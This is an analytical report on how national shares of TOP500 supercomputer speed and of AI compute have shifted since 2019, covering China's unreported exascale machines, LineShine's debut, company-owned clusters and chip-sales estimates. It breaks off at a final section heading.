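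Speeds also kept rising lower down the list. According to ServerNews, the speed needed for the top 50 rose 12%, from 49.9 to 55.8 petaflop/s, and the speed needed for last place rose 7.3%, to 2.86 petaflop/s. The speed needed for the top 100 rose only 4%. One of the 27 new systems was Chinese, a cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators run by the state-owned operator China Telecom. China's total still fell from about 30 systems in June to 18, as about half or more of the 27 machines that left the list were Chinese. China lost very little speed, because the departing machines were near the bottom.

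Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, attributes the lull to AI data centres absorbing the new hardware, while traditional supercomputers get lower priority. ServerNews instead describes a mature market in which leaders keep their positions. The rising thresholds fit either explanation. Shilov's has the stronger mechanism, since supercomputing centres and cloud companies order many of the same accelerators, but the list alone is not enough to decide between them because it includes few large AI clusters. If Shilov is right, the lull in November 2026 suggests that the fastest-changing part of the world's compute is no longer on the list.

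### How public purchasing produces the jumps

Governments bought most of the machines in the table of debuts, and the way they buy supercomputers makes national shares uneven. A centre wins a budget for a single machine and signs a contract years before delivery. Engineers then switch the machine on in one or two stages, and it runs with little change until its successor arrives. The Next Platform's *China Topples United States As Top Supercomputer User* (2016) put the price of the largest machines at around $200 million and noted that centres like to replace them every three or four years. In practice, the intervals have mostly been longer.

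| Buyer | Machines, with year of first entry and highest speed in petaflop/s | Years between entries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (US) | Titan 2012 (17.6), Summit 2018 (148.8), Frontier 2022 (1,353) | 6, 4 |
| Livermore (US) | Sequoia 2011 (17.2), Sierra 2018 (94.6), El Capitan 2024 (1,809) | 7, 6 |
| RIKEN (Japan) | K computer 2011 (10.5), Fugaku 2020 (442) | 9 |
| Eni (Italy) | HPC5 2020 (35.5), HPC6 2024 (477.9), HPC7 2026 (571.5) | 4, 2 |

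RIKEN's K computer accounted for 13.9% of the list's total performance when it debuted in 2011. Five years later it was still the fifth-fastest machine in the world, but its share had fallen to 1.9%. RIKEN waited nine years after the debut to replace it, with a machine 42 times as fast.

The American laboratories replace their machines on similar schedules but in different years. Frontier entered the list in 2022, Aurora in 2023 and El Capitan in 2024, so one laboratory's new machine arrives while another's is ageing. The American share is less volatile than the Japanese share mostly because the United States has three or more buyers at this scale, while Japan has one. In Meuer and colleagues' file, 17 of the top 19 machines in June 2026 date from 2023 or later, and only Frontier and Fugaku are older.

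Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has a budget of about €500 million over its lifetime. Half comes from the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the European Union and its partner countries buy supercomputers together, and half from the German federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The machine accounted for 6.7% of the total performance on the November 2025 list, or roughly €75 million per percentage point. A year later its share was 5.1%. A medium-sized economy can thus buy several percentage points of the TOP500 with a single budget line, so one parliamentary decision can reorder the countries below the United States.

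Aurora shows how uncertain the date can be. In June 2016 The Next Platform expected Oak Ridge to have Summit running in late 2017 and Argonne National Laboratory to follow in 2018 with Aurora, at a theoretical speed of about 180 petaflop/s. Summit entered the list in June 2018, half a year late and somewhat faster than planned. Aurora is dated 2023 in the June 2026 file, with a theoretical speed of 1,980 petaflop/s and an Rmax of 1,012. It arrived five years late and at least seven years after the plans became public, with 11 times the theoretical speed first planned. A projection of the American share based on the 2016 schedule would have got both the year and the size of the increase wrong.

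France has the next large European machine under contract. Its government announced an exascale machine in 2023, now named Alice Recoque. The buyers signed the contract with the French manufacturer Eviden and the American chip designer AMD on 18 November 2025, and installation was due to start in 2026. The planned theoretical speed is more than one exaflop/s. France's share of the list was at least 1.4% in November 2025. The five exascale machines now on the list reach between 51% and 82% of their theoretical speed on HPL, so a machine of exactly one exaflop/s would add about 2.5 to 4 percentage points to France's share if it joined the November 2026 list. By the time the machine runs, the list's total will be larger, so the gain will be smaller.

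Contracts like this one reveal many jumps two or three years ahead, though their dates are unreliable. By contrast, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) introduces LineShine as a previously unlisted system.

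## Machines that are not reported, and what the lists miss

Between November 2019 and November 2026, the number of Chinese machines on the TOP500 fell from 227 to 18. In that period Chinese centres ran at least four machines with a theoretical speed above one exaflop/s but submitted a result for only one. Some of the sudden changes in China's listed share are therefore changes in what Chinese operators chose to report. The gap is even larger for American companies, because most of them have never submitted their big AI clusters.

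### How China's count rose and fell

China had 37 machines on the list in June 2015, 109 six months later and 227 in November 2019. That last count was 45% of all entries, compared with 24% for the United States, but the American machines were ahead on speed.

Most of the Chinese entries were small. TaihuLight and an upgraded Tianhe-2 supplied 154 of China's 526 petaflop/s, and the other 225 machines averaged about 1.7 petaflop/s each. The slowest machine on the list ran at 1.14 petaflop/s, and the average American machine ran at 5.3.

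Many of the small machines were probably blocks of ordinary data-centre servers. The three suppliers with the most systems on that list, Lenovo, Sugon and Inspur, were all Chinese and accounted for 310 of the 500, according to TOP500. Ethernet, the standard network of commercial data centres, connected 258 systems, which together had only 29% of the total speed. A company that owns thousands of identical servers can run HPL on some of them and submit the result, so a country's count depends partly on how many of its companies choose to do this. China's lead in the 2019 count was therefore weak evidence that it had more compute.

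The table shows how the count and the share of speed have changed since then. The two estimates assume that machines that later left the list were about as fast as the slowest machine still on it.

| List | Chinese systems | China's share of speed | Speed needed to enter (petaflop/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2019 | 227 | 31.9% | 1.14 |
| November 2025 | 40 | 1.5–2% (estimate) | 2.57 |
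| June 2026 | 30 | about 13% (estimate) | 2.66 |
| November 2026 | 18 | 12.0% | 2.86 |

China's count keeps falling because old machines drop off the bottom of the list and almost nothing replaces them. The speed needed to enter has risen 2.5-fold since 2019, so a typical small Chinese machine from that year no longer qualifies, even if it is still running. Other countries' machines drop off the same way, but their owners submit new ones. According to TOP500's *El Capitan Retains Top Spot*, China's count fell from 63 to 46 in the six months to June 2025, and neither the June list nor the one before it had any new Chinese machines.

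These departures barely affect China's share of speed. Between June and November 2026, 13 Chinese machines left the list and one joined. If all 13 were slower than the new entry speed, their combined speed was at most 37 petaflop/s, or 0.2% of the list's total. LineShine added almost 60 times as much in June.

### The end of submissions

Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting supercomputers to the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* says that it stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, while Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) puts the end in 2023. Both may be right if China stopped submitting its largest machines first and smaller ones later. When Frontier first led the list in June 2022, a Chinese scientist who asked not to be named said that submissions had "halted indefinitely" because of the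 worsening relationship with the United States, according to South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*.

Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, a University of Tennessee computer scientist who co-founded the TOP500, that they were not permitted to submit to the list, according to Tom's Hardware. Dongarra thinks Beijing feared tougher American measures if it publicised its fastest machines, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Asia Financial.

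The timing is consistent with US trade restrictions being one motive. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?* points out that China's two exascale machines (those that reach at least one exaflop/s) ran HPL in March 2021, and that the US government put several Chinese supercomputing centres on a trade blacklist in April. The article also suggests that China may have wanted to take credit for reaching exascale first, by leaking the news, without publishing a score that Frontier might soon beat. This second motive could explain the silence about the two large machines, but not why Chinese operators stopped submitting small ones as well.

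Like the TOP500, the national Top 100 that a Chinese supercomputing conference published in 2023 left out China's exascale machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List*.

### OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and a third machine

The two machines that ran HPL in March 2021 were OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and Tianhe-3, the successor to Tianhe-2. Neither has ever been on the TOP500. The Next Platform, relying on an unnamed source, reported that each had a theoretical speed of about 1.3 exaflop/s and reached about 1.05 exaflop/s on HPL. Data Center Dynamics' *More details slip out about China's two secret exascale supercomputers* describes a second account, which David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program gave at a conference that November.

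Better evidence comes from scientists who have used the machines. Teams competing for the Gordon Bell Prize, a yearly supercomputing award, describe their machine and report how fast their program ran. In *Closing the "Quantum Supremacy" Gap*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) simulated a quantum circuit on 107,520 of OceanLight's nodes (the connected computers that make up a supercomputer) and sustained 1.2 exaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. No program can run faster than the hardware's theoretical maximum, so OceanLight's maximum at that precision must be at least 1.2 exaflop/s.

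*Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) gives each OceanLight processor a 64-bit peak of 13.8 teraflop/s, which comes to 1.49 exaflop/s across 107,520 single-processor nodes. That agrees with the 1.5 exaflop/s in *Unfolding an Atomistic World* (2026), a simulation study of reactor steel, and is somewhat higher than the press reports. An HPL score of 1.05 exaflop/s would then be 70% of peak, which is normal for a machine of this size.

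The evidence for Tianhe-3 is weaker. *Unfolding an Atomistic World* reports a peak of 1.6 exaflop/s and more than 110,000 nodes, each with a processor that runs at no more than 11.5 teraflop/s. At that speed, 110,000 nodes would reach about 1.27 exaflop/s, close to the press figure of 1.3, and reaching 1.6 would take around 139,000 nodes. The machine's peak is very likely above one exaflop/s, but it is uncertain by about a quarter.

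If the June 2022 list had included OceanLight and Tianhe-3 at 1.05 exaflop/s each, the two Chinese machines would have supplied 32% of the list's total, and Frontier's share would have been 17% instead of 25%.

Dongarra said at the time that the missing machines "alter the historical information that the list conveys" (quoted in Chik, *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*). A chart by Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2026), uses TOP500 figures to trace each country's flagship machine. China's line jumps 24-fold, directly from TaihuLight's 93 petaflop/s to LineShine's 2.2 exaflop/s. If TOP500 had included OceanLight, the chart would show an 11-fold step around 2021 and a doubling in 2026.

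A third large machine came to light in April 2026. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, trained AI models of atomic forces on two Chinese machines, LineShine and the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer (CNIS). CNIS has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each. The stated speeds of those 45,056 chips add up to 1.47 exaflop/s at 64 bits and 21 exaflop/s at 16 bits. At the efficiency of the listed exascale machines, CNIS would rank between fourth and sixth on the TOP500, but it isn't listed. According to TOP500 (2026), nobody reported another big Chinese system for the November edition.

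If OceanLight, Tianhe-3 and CNIS joined the November 2026 list, China's share would rise from 12% to about 24% and the American share would fall from 37.8% to about 33%. This comparison favours China because it adds known missing machines only for China.

### LineShine

According to Dongarra's *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), published on the day the machine was listed, engineers started developing LineShine's hardware in 2023. By August 2025 a pilot system of 256 nodes with the same model of processor was running, and the flame-simulation team used it. The Shenzhen centre unveiled the full machine in April 2026, when it had 20,480 nodes according to Zhou and colleagues. A second building phase ran until mid-June, according to the Institute of Physics Belgrade, and the June TOP500 lists the machine with 13,789,440 cores, or 22,680 nodes. So LineShine grew by about a tenth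 between its first scientific results and its TOP500 entry.

Each node has two LX2 processors, each with 304 Arm cores. The cores include circuits for multiplying matrices, which accelerators do in most other large machines. An LX2 reaches 60.3 teraflop/s at 64 bits, and its speed doubles each time the precision halves. Accelerators usually gain more from lower precision, and those in CNIS run 14 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64.

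LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts while running HPL, compared with 29.7 for El Capitan, and does about 15% less arithmetic per watt. It also leads on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data through memory, scoring 22.0 petaflop/s to El Capitan's 17.4.

The Shenzhen centre has published much less about where the processor comes from. Dongarra writes that its manufacturer and production process are not stated. Analysts at Jon Peddie Research have called the processor Huawei's LX2, according to ITPro's *A Chinese supercomputer just secured first place on the Top500 list*.

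China's reasons for submitting this machine are unclear. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that its first place did not surprise him: "What I'm surprised by is that they submitted it". Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks China hopes to persuade the world that export controls are useless. A wish for recognition fits the facts better than the protection Chinese chips offer against sanctions, since OceanLight also used Chinese processors but was not submitted. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC worked on OceanLight, according to The Next Platform's *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. The new machine's manufacturer is not named, which suggests that China still fears sanctions, since a named supplier would be easier to target.

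LineShine can train AI models, but it is not a leading machine for that work. Its theoretical speed at 16 bits is 11 exaflop/s, or about 11,000 H100-equivalents. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, LineShine reached 1.20 exaflop/s at 32 bits and CNIS reached 1.05. These tests overstate how well LineShine compares for AI training in general, because they used atomic-force models, which need 32-bit arithmetic. Chatbots train mostly at 16 bits or fewer, where CNIS has almost twice LineShine's theoretical speed. The team trained only its smallest model, with about one billion parameters, to completion.

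China's share of total speed on the list jumped from under 2% to about 13% in June 2026. The gain came from new hardware, but the starting share was too low because the list had left out OceanLight and Tianhe-3. If both machines had been counted before and after the jump, China's share would have risen from about 14% to about 22%. That is a gain of about eight points instead of eleven, and an increase of about half instead of a severalfold one.

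### Company clusters that never enter

Pilz and colleagues found that companies owned about 40% of the AI cluster speed in Epoch's dataset in 2019 and about 80% in 2025. Most of the companies with the largest clusters, including Amazon and Alphabet, do not compete for a place on the TOP500, according to Reuters. Microsoft is a partial exception. Its Eagle supercomputer was listed at 561.2 petaflop/s in both November 2025 and June 2026, although Microsoft has kept building AI data centres.

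Companies probably stay off the lists because they have little to gain. A benchmark run takes a cluster away from paying work, and HPL measures 64-bit arithmetic performance, which AI customers hardly use. Some public operators also abstain, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, according to The Next Platform.

Goodrich told Reuters that if the big cloud companies submitted their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". Nobody has published HPL scores for those clusters, so his claim is untested. But their lead over LineShine at the precision that matters for AI is large enough to make it believable.

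| Machine | Country | On the TOP500 | Theoretical speed at 16 bits (exaflop/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus, March 2025 | United States | No | 200 |
| El Capitan | United States | Yes | about 44 |
| CNIS | China | No | 21 |
| LineShine | China | Yes | 11 |
| OceanLight | China | No | 5.9 |

Pilz and colleagues estimate that El Capitan had 22% of Colossus's speed in March 2025. The three Chinese machines together had about 19%. So the machines that China has kept off the list matter a lot for its share of the TOP500, but adding them would hardly change a comparison of AI compute.

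The gap has almost certainly widened. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that growth continued, the largest cluster of November 2026 would run at about 920 exaflop/s at 16-bit precision. El Capitan would have about 5% of that speed and LineShine about 1%. A single delayed data centre could make these projections wrong by a large factor.

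Epoch's dataset fills part of the gap, but it includes only about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. Google's clusters are especially likely to be missing, because Google uses its TPU chips internally and publishes little about them. A new cluster usually enters the dataset after its owner announces it, so an announcement can change a country's share in the dataset much as a submission does on the TOP500.

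### Three checks on a reported jump

When a machine enters a list within a few months of its completion, as LineShine did, the jump in national share reflects new hardware, whereas a long delay means that someone decided to report an old machine. If OceanLight's owners submitted its 2021 result to the next TOP500, and nothing else changed, China's share would rise from 12.0% to 16.5% without any new chips. El Capitan's higher score in November 2025 is a smaller example of reported performance rising without a new machine, though that run also used 2.7% more cores.

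The next step is to compare the number of machines with their combined speed. If speed rises sharply while the count stays flat or falls, the increase comes from one large machine, as in China in June 2026. If the count rises much faster than speed, many owners of small systems have probably started to submit, and the change is a poor guide to the country's ability to train a frontier model. A count that shrinks for years without new entries is harder to interpret, because owners may have stopped buying machines or only stopped reporting them.

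A second source can help settle a claim about an unreported machine, provided it doesn't copy the first, as Epoch's dataset sometimes does for government machines. Scientific papers by a machine's users are better, since a reader can multiply the number of nodes by the speed of each chip and compare the result with the claim. By this check, OceanLight and Tianhe-3 account for at least 12 of the roughly 30 percentage points that China lost on the list between 2019 and November 2025. Both were running even though the list omitted them.

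CNIS is harder to check. Its specifications come from one team, which does not name the chipmaker, and nobody has published an HPL score for it. Its 21 exaflop/s should count as provisional until a second group describes the machine.

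## How national shares of AI clusters have moved since 2019

In the main public dataset of AI clusters, the United States had about 70% of total computing speed at the start of 2019 and about 75% in March 2025. China's share rose from about 20% to about 40% by the start of 2022, then fell to about 15%. By these figures, China's share of AI clusters has swung about as widely as national shares on the TOP500. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and the 40% figure for China is probably too high. Newer estimates based on chip sales suggest that the largest shares change gradually, by about one percentage point per quarter. One new cluster can still double a small country's share, but the country loses the gain within a year.

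### How the researchers found the clusters

To find clusters, Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster" in consecutive 12-day windows from January 2019 to March 2025, and separate searches for each country. The searches returned more than 20,000 websites. The researchers used GPT-4o to extract about 2,500 possible clusters from these sites, then checked them by hand. For TOP500 machines, they calculated the number of AI chips by dividing the listed accelerator cores by the number of cores per chip.

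Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong. The team keeps their search method private because some Chinese pages cited in earlier public reports later lost their content or turned into malware. Pilz, Rahman and colleagues also remove the names of Chinese clusters and round their figures to one significant digit in *GPU Clusters*, where the dataset is now kept. This rounding can change a cluster's listed speed by up to a third, so outsiders can't reliably test how much China's share depends on one machine.

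The country shares are based on 470 of the 825 entries. The researchers left out planned machines, probable duplicates, entries that might describe several sites, and clusters that were too small or too uncertain. When an owner enlarges a cluster, the new entry replaces the old one. A cluster's start date is usually the date of the first public report, which the researchers expect to be a few weeks to a few months late.

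Coverage is very uneven. The next table shows what part of the known or estimated chips the dataset recorded at the start of 2025.

| Chips | Part recorded |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's H100s | 43% |
| All Nvidia H100s and H200s | 20–37% |
| All Nvidia A100s (the generation before) | 8–16% |
| Google's H100s | 5% |
| Google's own TPU chips | under 4% |
| Chips of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok | 3% |
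| Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market | about 2% |
| Chips of Amazon, Apple and Tencent | 0% |

Coverage of China is better than the low figures for Chinese companies and chips suggest, because many Chinese entries give a total speed without naming a chip. Pilz and colleagues compared their Chinese total with one from the market research firm IDC and found that they had recorded 10–20% of China's 16-bit speed in every year from 2020 to 2024. They consider the country shares reliable partly because of this check, but they found no similar total for any other country, so they could not repeat it elsewhere.

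Federal Reserve staff (2026), using the same data up to July 2025, treat the Chinese figures as lower bounds. That is right for China's computing speed but not necessarily for its share, because the dataset also misses most clusters in other countries.

The 1% entry rule also lowers the recorded shares of countries that build only small clusters. The threshold was below 1,000 H100-equivalents until August 2024, but Colossus had pushed it to about 2,000 by March 2025. A country that opened a cluster of 1,500 H100s that month would have added nothing to its recorded share.

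### The shares in March 2025

The published shares are based on computing speed at 16-bit precision. In March 2025 the American clusters in the dataset had a combined speed of 9.1 × 10^20 FLOP/s, the Chinese clusters 1.9 × 10^20, and those in the European Union 5.6 × 10^19. If the American figure is 75% of the total, the total is about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. The European Union then has about 5%, and the rest of the world outside the United States and China has another 5%. Colossus alone was slightly faster than all the recorded Chinese clusters combined, and 3.5 times as fast as those in the European Union.

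The first version of the paper also gave national totals in H100-equivalents, 850,000 for the United States and 110,000 for China. That ratio is almost eight to one, while the ratio of 16-bit speeds is less than five to one. The conversion probably causes most of the difference. Pilz and colleagues took each cluster's speed at the lowest precision its chips support and divided it by the H100's 8-bit speed, which is twice its 16-bit speed. A cluster without an 8-bit figure therefore counts for only half of what its 16-bit speed implies, which probably affects many of the Chinese entries with no named chip. The shares of 75% and 15% match the 16-bit ratio.

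A May 2025 update by Epoch AI left both shares unchanged. Before that, the US share moved more than its first and last values suggest. If China really had 40% at the start of 2022, the United States had at most 60%, so the US share fell by at least ten points in three years and then rose by at least 15.

### Was China's 2022 peak real?

Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether China's rise to 40% was a real trend or an artefact of low coverage, and they warn that adding a single system can significantly change the distribution. OceanLight, which China never submitted to the TOP500, may be one such system. It was the fastest machine in the dataset in June 2021, at 5.95 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The researchers hesitated to count it because its processors work mainly as CPUs, but they included it because the chips support 16-bit arithmetic and the machine was among the ten fastest of its time.

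China's recorded total at the end of 2021 was 1.88 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If that was 40% of the dataset, the dataset's total was about 4.7 × 10^19 FLOP/s. OceanLight then accounted for 32% of China's recorded speed and, on that estimate, 13% of the dataset's total. It also supplied 72% of the growth in China's recorded speed during 2021, when fewer Chinese systems were added to the dataset than the year before.

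The American supercomputer Frontier had become the fastest by June 2022, with 1.44 × 10^19 FLOP/s, and was probably not yet part of the total at the start of that year.

| Change to the total at the start of 2022 | China's share |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 40% |
| Remove OceanLight | 31% |
| Add Frontier | 31% |
| Remove OceanLight and add Frontier | 23% |

So counting OceanLight explains about nine points of the 20-point rise since 2019, a bit less than half. Together, the inclusion of one borderline machine and the timing of another account for most of it. (These are rough figures, because the 40% is itself rounded. If it was really 38% or 42%, China's share without OceanLight comes out at 30% or 33%.)

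Differences in coverage between countries could explain the rest. At the end of 2021, the dataset held 12% of IDC's figure for China, 1.55 × 10^20 FLOP/s. If it also held 12% of the computing speed in other countries, China's true share was 40%. If it held 6% of the speed in other countries, China's share was about 25%, and if it held 4%, about 18%. Coverage that low is possible, given how few of Google's chips the researchers found.

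Growth rates also suggest that China's share really was higher in 2022 than it is now. According to IDC, China's computing capacity, measured at 16-bit precision, grew 2.8-fold between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 11-fold over two years. That rate may be too high for the early part of the period, because the underlying sales data start only in 2022 and leave out older chips. But even at 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which the leading clusters grew, world capacity would have grown 6.3-fold over two years, and China's share would have fallen by more than half. At that rate, if China's share was 10–15% at the end of 2024, it was roughly 22–34% at the start of 2023.

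A true Chinese share of between a fifth and a third in 2022 fits this evidence better than 40%. The fall since then is well supported, and the export controls the United States introduced in October 2022 are a likely cause. The rise before 2022 is much less certain. Epoch AI's sales estimates begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for other chip designers, so they can't show China's share in 2019.

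### Colossus as part of the total

Colossus shows how much the missing clusters matter for a volatility estimate. Its 1.98 × 10^20 FLOP/s was 16% of the total speed in the dataset in March 2025, a larger share than LineShine had of the TOP500 at its debut. But the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total, so Colossus's share of that total was about 1.6–3.2%. The table assumes that the missing clusters are spread across countries in the same way as the recorded ones.

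| Total | Speed (FLOP/s) | Colossus's part | American share without Colossus | Gain for a country with 1% that bought it instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | 1.2 × 10^21 | 16.3% | 70.1% | 16.2 points |
| Five times larger | 6.1 × 10^21 | 3.3% | 74.2% | 3.2 points |
| Ten times larger | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1.6% | 74.6% | 1.6 points |

Removing one machine from the dataset lowers the American share by five points and raises China's from 16% to 19%, but removing it from the estimated true total lowers the American share by less than one point. Measuring volatility from the dataset alone would overstate the effect of a single purchase by a factor of five to ten.

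Chip sales offer a separate check on the true total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. If that was the total at the end of 2025, and capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year, the total was about 5.6 million in March 2025. Colossus had 200,000, or 3.6% of that. This is close to the five-times row, which suggests that the dataset covers closer to 20% of the total than 10%.

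### From public laboratories to companies

Governments and universities owned about 60% of recorded computing speed in 2019. By 2025 their share was between 15% and 20%, depending on how one counts clusters with mixed ownership, and companies held nearly all of the rest. According to Pilz and colleagues, total speed grew 2.7-fold a year for private clusters and 1.8-fold for public ones. At those rates, the ratio of private to public speed grows about 11-fold in six years.

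The shift from government to company ownership decided which countries hold large shares. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be prominent because their governments bought large scientific machines. They now have marginal shares of AI clusters because the companies that took over are mostly American. In 2019 Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had 68% of the world cloud market, and they had enough customers to justify buying more chips. Public buyers also can't match the companies' budgets. The US government's Frontier and El Capitan supercomputers cost about $600 million each, while the hardware in xAI's Colossus cost an estimated $7 billion.

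The shift in ownership from national laboratories to technology companies should also make a large country's share smoother. A national laboratory buys one machine and keeps it for years, as with the K computer and Fugaku. A large technology company often builds dozens of clusters and keeps adding to them, so its purchases overlap. The United States has several such companies, so its share of AI clusters depends on their many purchases rather than on the few Department of Energy machines that determine its TOP500 share.

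Private ownership also makes the shares harder to measure. Government laboratories usually publish their machines' specifications, but companies may announce only their largest cluster, or disclose nothing so that competitors don't know what they have. As a result, the data on clusters became less complete in the fastest-growing part of the market.

### Counting chips instead of clusters

Epoch AI's newer estimates start from chips, so the researchers don't have to find each cluster. They use earnings reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures to estimate how many AI chips each designer has sold, then divide those chips among buyers. *AI Chip Owners* tracks companies this way, covering chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei and converting them to H100-equivalents by their 8-bit speed.

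According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Google is the largest single owner, yet Pilz and colleagues recorded only about a twentieth of its H100s and an even smaller share of its TPUs. The American share by ownership was at least 71% at the end of 2025, as the five companies' total excludes chips owned by xAI, Apple and other American companies.

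A third approach tracks chip shipments across borders. Manufacturers package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show where most of them go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, uses this method and estimates that the United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips China makes itself. The US share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the estimates.

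| Estimate | Date | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded clusters, by location | March 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Five companies' chips, anywhere in the world | End of 2025 | at least 71% | |
| AI compute acquired since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| New AI compute | First half of 2026 | 78% | |

Methods with different weaknesses all put the American share between 70% and 80%, which is good evidence that 75% is about right. China's 15% looks somewhat high, because the dataset's coverage of China doubled in 2024, from 10% to 20% of IDC's total. If the dataset covered 20% of China's computing speed in March 2025 but only 10% of everyone else's, China's true share was about 8%.

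China's share also depends on whether one counts chips or compute. By 何's account, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average chip in China is about half as fast as the average chip elsewhere. Rated speeds may also overstate China's compute. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of compute in China, but cautions that rated speed may not reflect real-world performance.

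Smuggling makes China's share more uncertain than the table suggests. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million, or 13% of the 15 million worldwide. China's share would be about 11% with the low estimate and about 20% with the high one. This nine-point range is wider than any change in China's share since 2024 that the chip data could show. The range also excludes compute that Chinese customers rent abroad.

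These estimates don't measure who trains frontier models, because most frontier developers rent their chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, but that the five developers with the most compute probably had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves cloud customers or runs older uses of AI, such as recommending posts and videos.

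### Are AI shares steadier than TOP500 shares?

The five American companies gained eight points of AI share in seven quarters, or about 4.6 points a year. That is close to the American share of the TOP500, which moved by an average of 4.3 points a year between 2016 and 2019. Relative to the size of each share, the AI figure moved less, at about 7% a year compared with 12% for the TOP500. The two differ more clearly in how abruptly they move. The American TOP500 share fell by almost nine points in six months because a Japanese machine arrived, but no single purchase could change the AI share that much.

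| | TOP500, November 2026 | All AI compute, estimates for 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest machine's part of the total | 11.2% | 2–4% |
| American share without its largest machine | 31.5%, down from 37.8% | about 74.5%, down from 75% |
| Growth of the total in a year | 1.4-fold (average since 2020) | 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold |
| Time in which an unchanged machine loses half its share | 1.9 years | 7 to 9 months |
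| Part of the total that is less than six months old | about 5% | 37–45% |

In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You measured the 2.5-fold growth rate in quarterly sales since 2024. The figure for the largest machine comes from Colossus in March 2025. Its successor, Colossus 2, is now the world's largest AI data centre, but does not seem to have changed that figure much. If Colossus 2 has the 1.4 million H100-equivalents in its 2025 plan, it holds 3–4% of the total in late 2026.

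China's AI share also depends far less on one site than its TOP500 share does. LineShine supplies 93% of China's listed speed on the TOP500. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of Colossus 2's. Using the same planned figure for Colossus 2, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of the 2 million that China had at the end of 2025. Unless China has an AI site many times larger than Horinger, no single closure or announcement could change its true share by more than about one percentage point.

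The last row of the table is a reason not to rely too much on large shares staying steady. More than a third of all AI compute is under six months old, so a country keeps its share only if it keeps buying at the same rate. If the United States held 75% of the total but received only 60% of new chips for half a year, because of a power shortage or a change in trade rules, its share would drop to between 68% and 70%. On the TOP500, where only about 5% of the November 2026 total had been added since June, the same interruption would lower its share by less than one point. The American share of AI compute has been steady because several companies have kept buying most of the supply. A shock that hit all of them at once could change that share faster than any supercomputer has changed a large country's TOP500 share.

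A large global total does little to steady small countries' shares. If a country with 75,000 of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents (0.5%) opened a cluster of 100,000 (half the size of Colossus), its share would rise by only 0.7 points but more than double, to 1.2%. A single machine has similarly multiplied Finland's and Switzerland's shares of the TOP500. With global AI capacity growing 3.3-fold a year and no further purchases, the country's share would return to 0.5% in about eight and a half months, compared with about 2.3 years at the TOP500's growth rate.

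## Why AI capacity arrives in large steps

Small countries' AI shares jump because most of their compute often comes from one or two campuses, and developers open a campus one or two buildings at a time. A 100-megawatt building full of 2026 Nvidia chips holds about 126,000 H100-equivalents. That is about a quarter of a percent of the world's AI compute, but it can be more than a small country's entire previous capacity. Announcements make the jumps look larger and earlier than they are. In May 2025 the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). In late November 2026 Epoch AI, in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, still put the running capacity of the campus's first cluster at zero.

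Developers usually describe a campus by its power, because they choose many of the chips later. The figure normally means IT power, which is the power that reaches the computers. Epoch AI estimates that cooling and other equipment add another 20–50%. The compute per megawatt depends on when the chips arrive. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi to hold about 1,265 H100-equivalents per megawatt, and the next 800 MW, a year later, to hold about 2,200.

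### From announcement to running chips

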